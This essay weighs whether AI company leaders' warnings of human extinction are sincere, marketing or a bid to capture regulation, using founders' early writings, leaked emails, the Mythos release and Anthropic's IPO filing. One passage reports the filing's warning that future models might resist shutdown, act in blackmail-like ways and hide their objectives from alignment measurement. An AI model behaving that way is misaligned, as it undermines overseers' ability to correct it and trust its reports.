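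The transcript therefore supports Alexander's claim less strongly than he says, though it still helps him. Amodei spent hours arguing about superintelligence when this could do nothing for his career. He evidently became more alarmed after October 2013, as he moved into AI work. Learning more about a technology is an ordinary reason for becoming afraid of it, though a cynic may find the change suspicious. It came well before Anthropic existed.

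By July 2017 Amodei was a salaried employee of OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, that he mainly worked on safety and that a third person was about to join him and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He had no company that could profit from this warning, but he did have a small professional interest in giving it, since he was trying to build up his team and some of the listeners were looking for this kind of work.

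The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of a presentation in which Hedley told OpenAI's executives how they might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win. Hedley was speaking years later, and Brockman may remember it differently. If the account is right, it is the best evidence in Amodei's favour, because his side made the proposal in private to executives who did not want to hear it. The proposal also resembles the agreements among companies that Amodei called for in September 2026, so he did not think up that remedy to protect Anthropic.

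More evidence came up on the last day of testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Musk had once called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reports that Amodei then helped to award Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a donkey's backside. The award mocked one of OpenAI's founding donors, so Amodei's part in it was unlikely to help his career there.

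In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. Alexander relies on an account in Fortune, which says they were worried about a lack of safety in scaling up ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of 2022, so they must have been worried about its predecessors instead. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the founders had shared two beliefs: language models would keep improving greatly with more computing power, and they needed strong guardrails. The first belief is as good a reason to invest in the technology as to fear it. Leaving a job over safety is hard to explain if the worry was fake, but the founders left to build the same technology, which makes their departure more ambiguous evidence. By 2023 Amodei also had a product on the market and an interest in telling the story this way.

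### Sam Altman

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog on 25 February 2015. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and had no AI lab. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. The machine, he thought, was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, while pursuing some other goal that needed the resources they were using, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He thought progress might look slow and then speed up sharply once software began to improve itself, and he would not say whether this was ten years away or a hundred.

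In the second post, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, Altman called for the United States and all other governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Unlike Amodei's 2013 remarks, these posts contain nearly the same warning that their author gives today.

Alexander points out that Altman wrote this ten months before he started OpenAI. That is about right for the public launch on 11 December 2015, but Altman was planning a lab much sooner. On 25 May, three months after the first post, he emailed Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether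 Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-like pay for the staff if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

The gap is so short that Altman may already have had a lab in mind in February, but that would not make the posts insincere. The reasoning in the email follows on from the posts and concludes that, because AI is dangerous and nobody can stop it, the right people should build it first. That conclusion is convenient for a man who would like to build AI, but someone who fears AI could also reach it honestly.

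In the private email, Altman was asking Musk, a billionaire, for support. Musk had been warning about AI in public since the previous year, so anyone who wanted his backing would have stressed the danger, whatever they believed themselves. Musk later complained in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had exploited his early support for an altruistic project. At the trial, several witnesses, including the former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. In Altman's case, the public posts from February may be better evidence of what he believed than the later private messages, because the posts came before any known request to Musk.

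In June 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Alexander thinks this was the one time Altman was completely honest, while others call it a joke. People do joke about things they believe, so the remark is weak evidence either way, and Altman's emails from that month are more informative.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan for a lab of seven to ten people that would try to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The same message contains the passage in the published emails that is most awkward for Alexander, about a letter in favour of regulation that the two men had evidently been discussing. Altman proposed releasing it once the lab was under way, with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world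 needed for safety. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

Altman had already called for regulation in public, so he would not have been inventing an opinion for the letter. But he was timing it to suit his lab and drafting in advance an explanation that would sound spontaneous. Critics suspect the companies of doing much the same today.

Later that year Altman also proposed limits on himself. The Verge lists an October email in which he suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted OpenAI's bylaws to require its directors to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He made these promises to a donor, but they would have restricted him too if he had kept them.

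### Elon Musk

Musk's warnings go back to 2014. *Neuron Makers* recounts that in early August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that "we are summoning the demon" with AI. He called it our biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight.

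Alexander says that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time, which is inaccurate. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in early 2014, and that March he joined a funding round for Vicarious, a Californian start-up that was trying to build general-purpose AI. Tesla was also introducing Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, that autumn. In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had made the two investments to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Even if that was untrue, his warnings were unlikely to make him money from either investment, because Google had already bought DeepMind by the time he talked about demons, and suggesting that governments might have to regulate AI was a poor way to raise the value of a stake in Vicarious. Alexander's conclusion still holds, but he should have written that Musk had some investments in AI and did not yet have a lab.

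In early January 2015 Musk attended an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. Afterwards he gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few other organisations in the field, at about $1 million each. His gift would have covered both budgets for about five years. It was a small part of Musk's wealth, but far more than he needed to spend to look concerned, and it brought his companies no obvious benefit.

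He wrote similar things in private. In November 2015 he offered Altman as much time as would be useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla. He explained that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then "action should follow belief". The next April he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit for developing safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses humans in all areas), and added that he hoped it was not paving the road to hell with good intentions. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years.

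In these emails, though, Musk worried less about extinction than about who would control AI. He especially feared DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* (Tom's Hardware) quotes him as saying it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a December 2018 email indexed by Tech Emails, he gave OpenAI no chance of being relevant and wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands.

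A fear that a rival will win is hard to tell apart from ordinary competitiveness. In 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control of it. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, but that Musk's own plan would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

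By then he was also competing with OpenAI for staff. In June 2017 he had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from it for Tesla, and by February 2018 he thought only Tesla could hope to rival Google. Everything he now proposed to do about the danger would also have given him more power over AI or made one of his companies bigger, though he may have been as frightened as ever.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

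DeepMind is older than the other frontier companies. Hassabis and Legg founded it with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, so a warning from 2014 or 2015 can't show that either man was worried before he had a company.

Legg's concern predates DeepMind. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) quotes him, without giving dates, as describing superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power" and as "the number one risk for this century". The first phrase appears in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which he wrote mainly for his examiners and a few specialists when he had no company. The second comes from a 2011 interview with a contributor to LessWrong, a rationalist website, when DeepMind was a year old and had no product to advertise.

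The evidence for Hassabis is weaker. When Google bought DeepMind for $400 million in 2014, DeepMind required Google to set up an ethics board for AI as a condition of the sale. A seller who cares only about the price has little reason to demand this. But Hassabis had been running the company for four years by then, so the demand is evidence that he cared about the risks of AI but doesn't show when he began to. However, he had chosen a co-founder who had already written about the dangers of superintelligence, so he must have known of them from the beginning.

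### What the founders of OpenAI wrote to each other

In their messages, the founders treat the danger as real, but they also openly discuss the advantages of being the people who care about it. The greatest advantage was in hiring. OpenAI's first offers were for $175,000 a year, while Brockman knew of one researcher who was getting $800,000 at Facebook. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day, Altman reported that the new staff were saying they were ready for DeepMind's counter-offers, because DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Alexander's argument overlooks this advantage. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2015, but it was already competing for employees, and its mission to protect humanity helped it recruit them.

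One of Alexander's own essays appears in the emails. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he criticised OpenAI's plan to share its work freely. He granted that sharing made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI. On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour. He evidently took the risk seriously, and he agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But OpenAI's leaders were then praising openness in interview after interview, and Sutskever justified this public commitment by its usefulness in hiring. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment purposes.

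Brockman combined the two in a similar way. In January 2018 he told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said that OpenAI must not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Hedley, by contrast, remembered him asking only how to win. The quoted sentence also comes from a plan for growth, under the heading "Moral high ground", which Brockman called OpenAI's biggest tool. He also reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people were very eager to invest.

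The same email shows that two of OpenAI's founders suspected other organisations of faking concern about safety, long before bloggers made the accusation against AI companies that Alexander rejects. Brockman wanted OpenAI to make a real effort on safety instead of the "fig leaf" that, he said, Musk had noticed at other institutions. He also believed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, to draw attention away from OpenAI.

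In a September 2017 letter to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because they thought their shares were good enough. After nearly two years of working with Altman, they still did not know whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, so they asked him that and how AGI connected to his political goals.

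Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish messages selectively. OpenAI published one from November 2015 in which Musk suggests a standard corporation with a nonprofit alongside it, while the trial exhibits include another from the same month in which he proposes an independent charity. But Musk's lawyers had reason to look for a message in which Altman admitted that the danger was only a sales pitch, and the messages that made news were about control, money and Google instead. This is some evidence that Altman's fears were sincere, though the lawyers might have searched harder if the case had been about the danger itself.

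### From early fears to present warnings

Only Hassabis lacks dated evidence of interest in the danger from before his company existed, although Amodei's earliest evidence is mostly of doubt.

| Leader | Earliest dated evidence | Position at the time | First AI company he helped to found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shane Legg | Doctoral thesis, 2008 | Doctoral student | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Dario Amodei | MIRI discussion, October 2013 (largely sceptical); safety work by 2017 | Biophysicist, then OpenAI employee | Anthropic, 2021 |
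| Demis Hassabis | Condition of the sale to Google, 2014 | Head of DeepMind | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Elon Musk | Public warnings, 2014 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, investor in AI start-ups | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Sam Altman | Blog posts, February 2015 | Head of Y Combinator | OpenAI, 2015 |

These dates refute the crudest form of all three charges, that the leaders made up the danger once they had a business to protect. They also help explain which executives give warnings now. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an earlier defence of the leaders' sincerity, points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind warn of extinction, while most of the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia dismiss or play down the risk. Mark Zuckerberg was already calling Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016, when he had an AI lab of his own. If talk of extinction were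 simply good for an AI business, Zuckerberg should have taken it up too, so the leaders' views before the boom are a better guide to what they say now than their business interests are.

The early fears also help explain why the companies exist. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google would do, and Amodei left OpenAI partly because he feared what it would do. Each of them then needed a great deal of money. In 2018 Musk told his co-founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". The Associated Press article *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, which quotes that email, says people still dispute how far profit drove OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, now valued at $852 billion. Altman had no such business when he wrote his blog posts in February 2015.

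His old posts therefore cannot explain why he repeats the warning in 2026, or why he prefers one law to another. In June 2015 he wanted to hold back the regulation letter, which is the closest thing to direct evidence about his timing. He believed in regulation, but he planned to ask for it when it suited his lab, which then had no staff, product or investors.

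## Do warnings of extinction help a company sell its products and shares?

In May 2023, half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Platformer, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*). Altman and Amodei both had chatbots to sell by then, so the warning might also have been good for business.

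### The charge and the people who make it

The linguist Emily Bender was among the first to argue that the warnings benefit AI companies commercially. In March 2023 she and three co-authors, including the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, replied to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They called such letters hype and argued that talk of machines that might take over makes text-generating software seem to have powers it doesn't have, which benefits the companies selling it.

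People with otherwise very different views have since made the same charge. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, accused a few entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers of their technology "to gin up investor interest". In September 2026 the left-leaning Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* attributed the alarm partly to "cynical marketing reasons". The right-leaning Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* described Anthropic's warnings as a commercially useful kind of doom that could help hype its IPO. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called Anthropic's warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. In October the economist Paul Krugman joked that Anthropic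 was telling him to buy its shares because AI might wipe out the human race, according to Davis (2026).

The argument behind the charge is that a technology that could overpower humanity must be extremely capable, and investors pay for capability, especially when a company's valuation depends on profits it has yet to earn. On this view, journalists then spread the message for free, because warnings of extinction are more newsworthy than many product launches.

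In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cited research going back to the 1940s showing that people, particularly educated or sceptical ones, find an argument more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses. An executive who admits that AI could go badly wrong therefore sounds more believable when he promises that it will cure diseases. According to the newsletter The State of AI, for five years talk of existential risk had also been a cheap way for Anthropic to set itself apart from its competitors as the careful company.

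This version of the marketing charge can be true even if nobody is lying. Defector's writer allowed that the alarmed engineers might believe what they said, and Dossier's writer thought that most of them did. Alexander's first two arguments offer proof of sincerity, so they do not answer this version of the charge.

The charge can be tested. If companies warn of extinction to sell products and shares, they should issue the warnings around launches and fundraising, address them to customers and investors, and describe the danger vividly in the documents that investors read. Managers should also be pleased when their staff issue warnings too. Timing is the weakest of these tests, because a frontier company launches a model or raises money every few months, so almost any warning comes shortly before one or the other.

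### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson writes that nothing happened except greater intrigue about what OpenAI was building.

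The intrigue probably helped OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm that March and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. But the publicity had no product to sell, because OpenAI did not start charging for access to its models until 2020. The release did no harm, but that is poor evidence that OpenAI was bluffing. It had said it was unsure how dangerous the model was, and releasing it in stages is a reasonable way to find out.

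Alexander's account of the company in those years makes a deliberate stunt less likely. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he describes Amodei as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei led a safety faction against Brockman's business faction, which usually won. If everyone at OpenAI had thought withholding models was good marketing, the business faction would have had good reason to support it.

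The GPT-2 episode is a precedent for saying that a model is too dangerous to release, which is a claim about what the model can already do. Nobody at OpenAI suggested that GPT-2 might kill everyone.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic made the same kind of claim about Mythos, a far more capable model. It said Mythos could find flaws in a wide range of software, including operating systems and browsers. Some were zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release and gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Through Project Glasswing, it would help technology firms secure their software before anyone else got the model.

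This case fits the marketing charge well. Anthropic publicised the danger with what Olson called a slick video and a blog post. Within two months, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its IPO documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share sales. The danger was also the selling point, because a bank's head of security who read about it learned that Anthropic had a remarkable tool for finding holes in the bank's software and that other people would be using it first.

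Olson wrote that, without seeing the model, it was hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering. Events over the following months supported Anthropic's warning better than those of 2019 had supported OpenAI's. By late October Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, was tracking AI-assisted break-ins under the name "The Hackening". Security researchers had carried out most of the important ones, so there had been no major damage, but he didn't expect that luck to last. The warning about Mythos was good advertising largely because it was true. Anthropic also gave up sales by turning away every customer who was not on the list.

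### Present abilities and future catastrophe

Statements about what a model does today work most directly as advertising, because a customer can buy a model that finds software flaws. Hubinger fears superintelligence, which no one can buy, and he rated the risk from present models as low. Predictions about jobs work almost as directly. In January Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which frightens workers but may interest an employer with a large payroll.

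Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, but by April 2026 Olson thought that kind of doom had gone out of fashion and company leaders were talking about jobs and cybersecurity instead. If extinction had been the best sales pitch available, they probably would not have moved away from it that spring, when Anthropic was preparing its IPO. The change was not complete, since Amodei had published a long essay on the catastrophic risks of AI that January.

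The distinction is less clear for investors than for customers. Anyone who says that AI may kill everyone within ten years is also forecasting that the companies' models will improve enormously in that time, and a shareholder may hear only the forecast. But a company can make that forecast without mentioning death. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that a coming IPO may have pushed OpenAI to do well on the hacking benchmark that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the more he talks to people connected to the AI companies, the more he attributes the companies' reckless behaviour to sincere futurist beliefs.

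### The publicity after Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned seven weeks before Anthropic made its IPO documents public, and his post reached more people than most advertising campaigns do. The charge that warnings of extinction are marketing looks strong in this case if we consider only the timing and the attention.

Coxon's and Hubinger's statements were much less useful to the company. Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A company that wanted to seem both powerful and careful would be unlikely to choose to have its alignment science lead admit this. Two days after the resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the affair as a problem for the lawyers drafting the IPO documents, calling the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor".

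Defector's writer had a subtler suspicion, that alarmed insiders want people to accept AI as inevitable. On this view, once the public is debating how to build AI safely, nobody is asking whether to build it at all. This explains why so many alarmed insiders stay in their jobs, and it fairly describes Anthropic's founding argument. The writer's further claim, that insiders overwhelmingly do not want to slow AI down, is less convincing. More than a thousand people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for the means to slow AI down, and Amodei called for a slowdown within days of the resignation.

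### Who may talk about extinction

If the warnings are marketing, AI companies should want their employees to repeat them. Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies instead discourage current staff from speaking. He cites interviews about existential risk that Palisade Research, a nonprofit studying dangerous AI behaviour, recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Most such interviews are with people who have left, which he attributes to companies, especially Anthropic, discouraging current staff mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He adds that the most worried employees would not keep resigning in order to talk if their employers wanted the warnings spread.

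A sceptic can reply that firms control the messages they value most. A drinks company does not let its chemists write its advertisements, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to restrict what everyone says. Anthropic might want Amodei to describe the danger in a polished essay but not want 5,000 employees to describe it on X. Restrictions on staff show that a firm wants to control the message, which it could want whether it was using the danger as a sales pitch or trying to keep it quiet.

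If a company used fear as marketing, its official statements should be at least as alarming as what its employees say privately. But Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers moderate their wording for the press. He and Mowshowitz both want people to take the danger more seriously, and neither has offered a count of refused requests or a written policy. Hubinger also kept his job after his post, so the pressure at Anthropic evidently has limits.

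### What the warnings cost

Alexander's third argument, that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb", needs evidence that the warnings hurt the companies. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) argues that they do. He imagines a door-to-door salesman who says that his microwave will paralyse the whole family and that microwaves like it have a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would show the salesman out and call the FBI.

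Warning buyers about extinction is less foolish than the microwave comparison suggests, which helps the marketing charge. A family can avoid being paralysed by not buying the microwave, but a firm can't protect itself by refusing to subscribe to Claude, because everyone would die anyway. Its subscription makes extinction only negligibly more likely, so it may as well ignore the danger and buy the capability. Investors are in the same position. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically.

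Voters and politicians are a different audience because they can refuse AI on everyone's behalf. Mowshowitz relays September polling by David Shor in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters reminded them of the risk from China. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Mowshowitz wants that outcome, but he doubts that the shift in opinion would be as large if it were adjusted for how much AI was in the news.

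Fear of extinction is only one source of this hostility. In Shor's poll, 80% expected widespread job losses, a larger share than expected a threat to human survival. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* says that voters in the November midterm elections turned against data centres and elected Democrats who are likely to slow their construction. Many people who object to a data centre near their home have never thought about superintelligence.

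Some of the opposition has been physical. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people demanded an end to the AI race. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had posted in a chat group run by PauseAI, an activist organisation. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many social media users cheered it. Altman's statements may have had nothing to do with the man's beliefs, but an executive who tells the public that his industry could end humanity takes a personal risk that most salesmen don't.

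Warnings of extinction have led to a bill in Congress that would shut down the companies' central project. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It has not become law. Mowshowitz credits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with converting Casar. Both writers work outside the companies. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but after Coxon resigned, a meeting Soares had arranged with one representative drew about six more, who asked how much time was left.

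The White House has also been hostile, and Trump called the danger a hoax. His administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this dispute began when Anthropic refused the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though people sometimes mistakenly attribute it to the company's warnings of extinction. In February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. Anthropic lost government business because it limited how its models may be used, and it might have set those limits without ever mentioning extinction.

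These harms to the companies support Alexander's argument only to the extent that their leaders could foresee them. In 2023 a warning brought respectful hearings and flattering profiles, and The State of AI is probably right that it did the companies little harm. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes the founders as baffled that the public believed them. That suggests they did not expect a backlash, so a clumsy marketing campaign could have had the same result. By September 2026 the companies knew the risks, because protesters had been to their offices and someone had attacked Altman's home. Amodei and Altman still made their strongest appeals for a slowdown that month. Alexander's argument is much stronger when applied to those appeals than to the 2023 statement.

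### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, the things that could hurt an investor. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that this section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. The IPO scholar Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are normal. Anthropic's, however, includes human extinction among the risks.

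According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people developed and operated it without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if someone misused or weaponised it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company attributing these concerns to people "both within our organization" and elsewhere. Anthropic also warned that future models might resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail, and that its ability to measure how well it had aligned its models might decline because they were getting better at hiding their objectives. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

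Reporters found this astonishing. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". He noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. The two reactions are compatible because the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say in public.

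| Subject | In public | In the filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or catastrophe | Amodei: 10–25% chance of a civilisational catastrophe. Hubinger: more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years | A brief, conditional mention of "existential risks" |
| AI that builds better AI | Amodei: a main reason to slow down | The core of the business plan, without which Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals |
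| Slowing down | Amodei: the industry must pace the frontier | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, but the rest must be industry-wide |

The last two rows follow Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Anthropic had also said publicly that companies should act together on slowing down, so its statements on that point differ mostly in emphasis. The difference over self-improving AI is much larger. Anthropic told investors it was counting on self-improving AI, which Amodei told the public was a reason for alarm.

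If fear of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to describe the risk vividly to investors. Instead, it worded the risk cautiously in a section that lawyers write to protect the company from lawsuits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because lawyers word everything cautiously. They also could not leave extinction out, since after Hubinger's post an investor who lost money in an AI disaster could have asked why the company had not mentioned what its own staff believed.

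Anthropic had more freedom on the cover and in the founders' letter, and it used both to advertise its carefulness. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) ties the company's legal form to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders wrote in their letter that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. This supports a modest version of the marketing charge, because Anthropic presents itself to investors as the responsible maker of a dangerous technology, and the pitch works only if they believe there is some danger. It is uncertain whether the pitch makes them pay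 more. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

### How buyers responded

Anthropic went public on a Thursday in November, in the largest IPO in history. Its shares initially rose by more than 34%, taking its market value to $2 trillion, and then fell back. The rest of the market fell that day for the sixth day in a row. The New Republic found it curious that Amodei was on top. Investors call hyping assets you own "talking your book", and the magazine wrote that Amodei had tended to "drag his book" by warning of catastrophe.

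The IPO shows that years of warnings did not prevent a company from reaching an enormous valuation, but not that they helped. Dossier was already citing reports of a $2 trillion IPO in September, and investors had many other reasons to buy, such as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before.

That was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz blames stronger competition and several models that customers disliked, and he reports that growth picked up again after the company released a better model, Opus 5.5. Coxon resigned near the end of the weak quarter, and the recovery followed in October. A better product is a simpler explanation for the recovery than the publicity.

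According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, Anthropic's shares fell after the announcement in November that a researcher had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that displays of power raise a company's value, though one fall in a nervous market proves little. If investors did not reward the proof, they may not be quick to reward warnings of extinction either.

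No available figures isolate the effect of the warnings on Anthropic's share price or sales. Until November the company had no publicly traded shares, so it had no daily price to compare with the dates of its leaders' statements. Each major warning also came with other news about models, revenue or politics.

Amodei kept issuing warnings after the shares went on sale. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund has one of its largest holdings in Anthropic and who is married to Amodei's chief of staff, thinks the company's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. He expects $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions, which is nearly two-thirds less but still about five times the company's current annualised revenue.

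## Would the rules the companies ask for shut out their rivals?

The capture charge is the easiest of the three to check because the companies have put much of what they want from governments in writing. On 16 October 2026, the day after Alexander's essay appeared, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. AI safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak, whereas anyone who believed the capture charge would have expected rules too strict for smaller companies to meet.

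### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation themselves and shape it to suit them, because a government can keep out new competitors in a way that a company can't on its own. This contradicted the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between American states, had not allowed in one new major airline since its creation in 1938. Each existing airline gained enough from this to make lobbying worthwhile, while no single passenger lost enough to organise against it.

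In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often have respectable supporters. Baptists in the American South had religious reasons for wanting a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it gave them a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument to use in public, and the bootleggers profited. Neither group had to lie, and one person can have both motives, so proof that Amodei sincerely fears extinction doesn't answer the capture charge.

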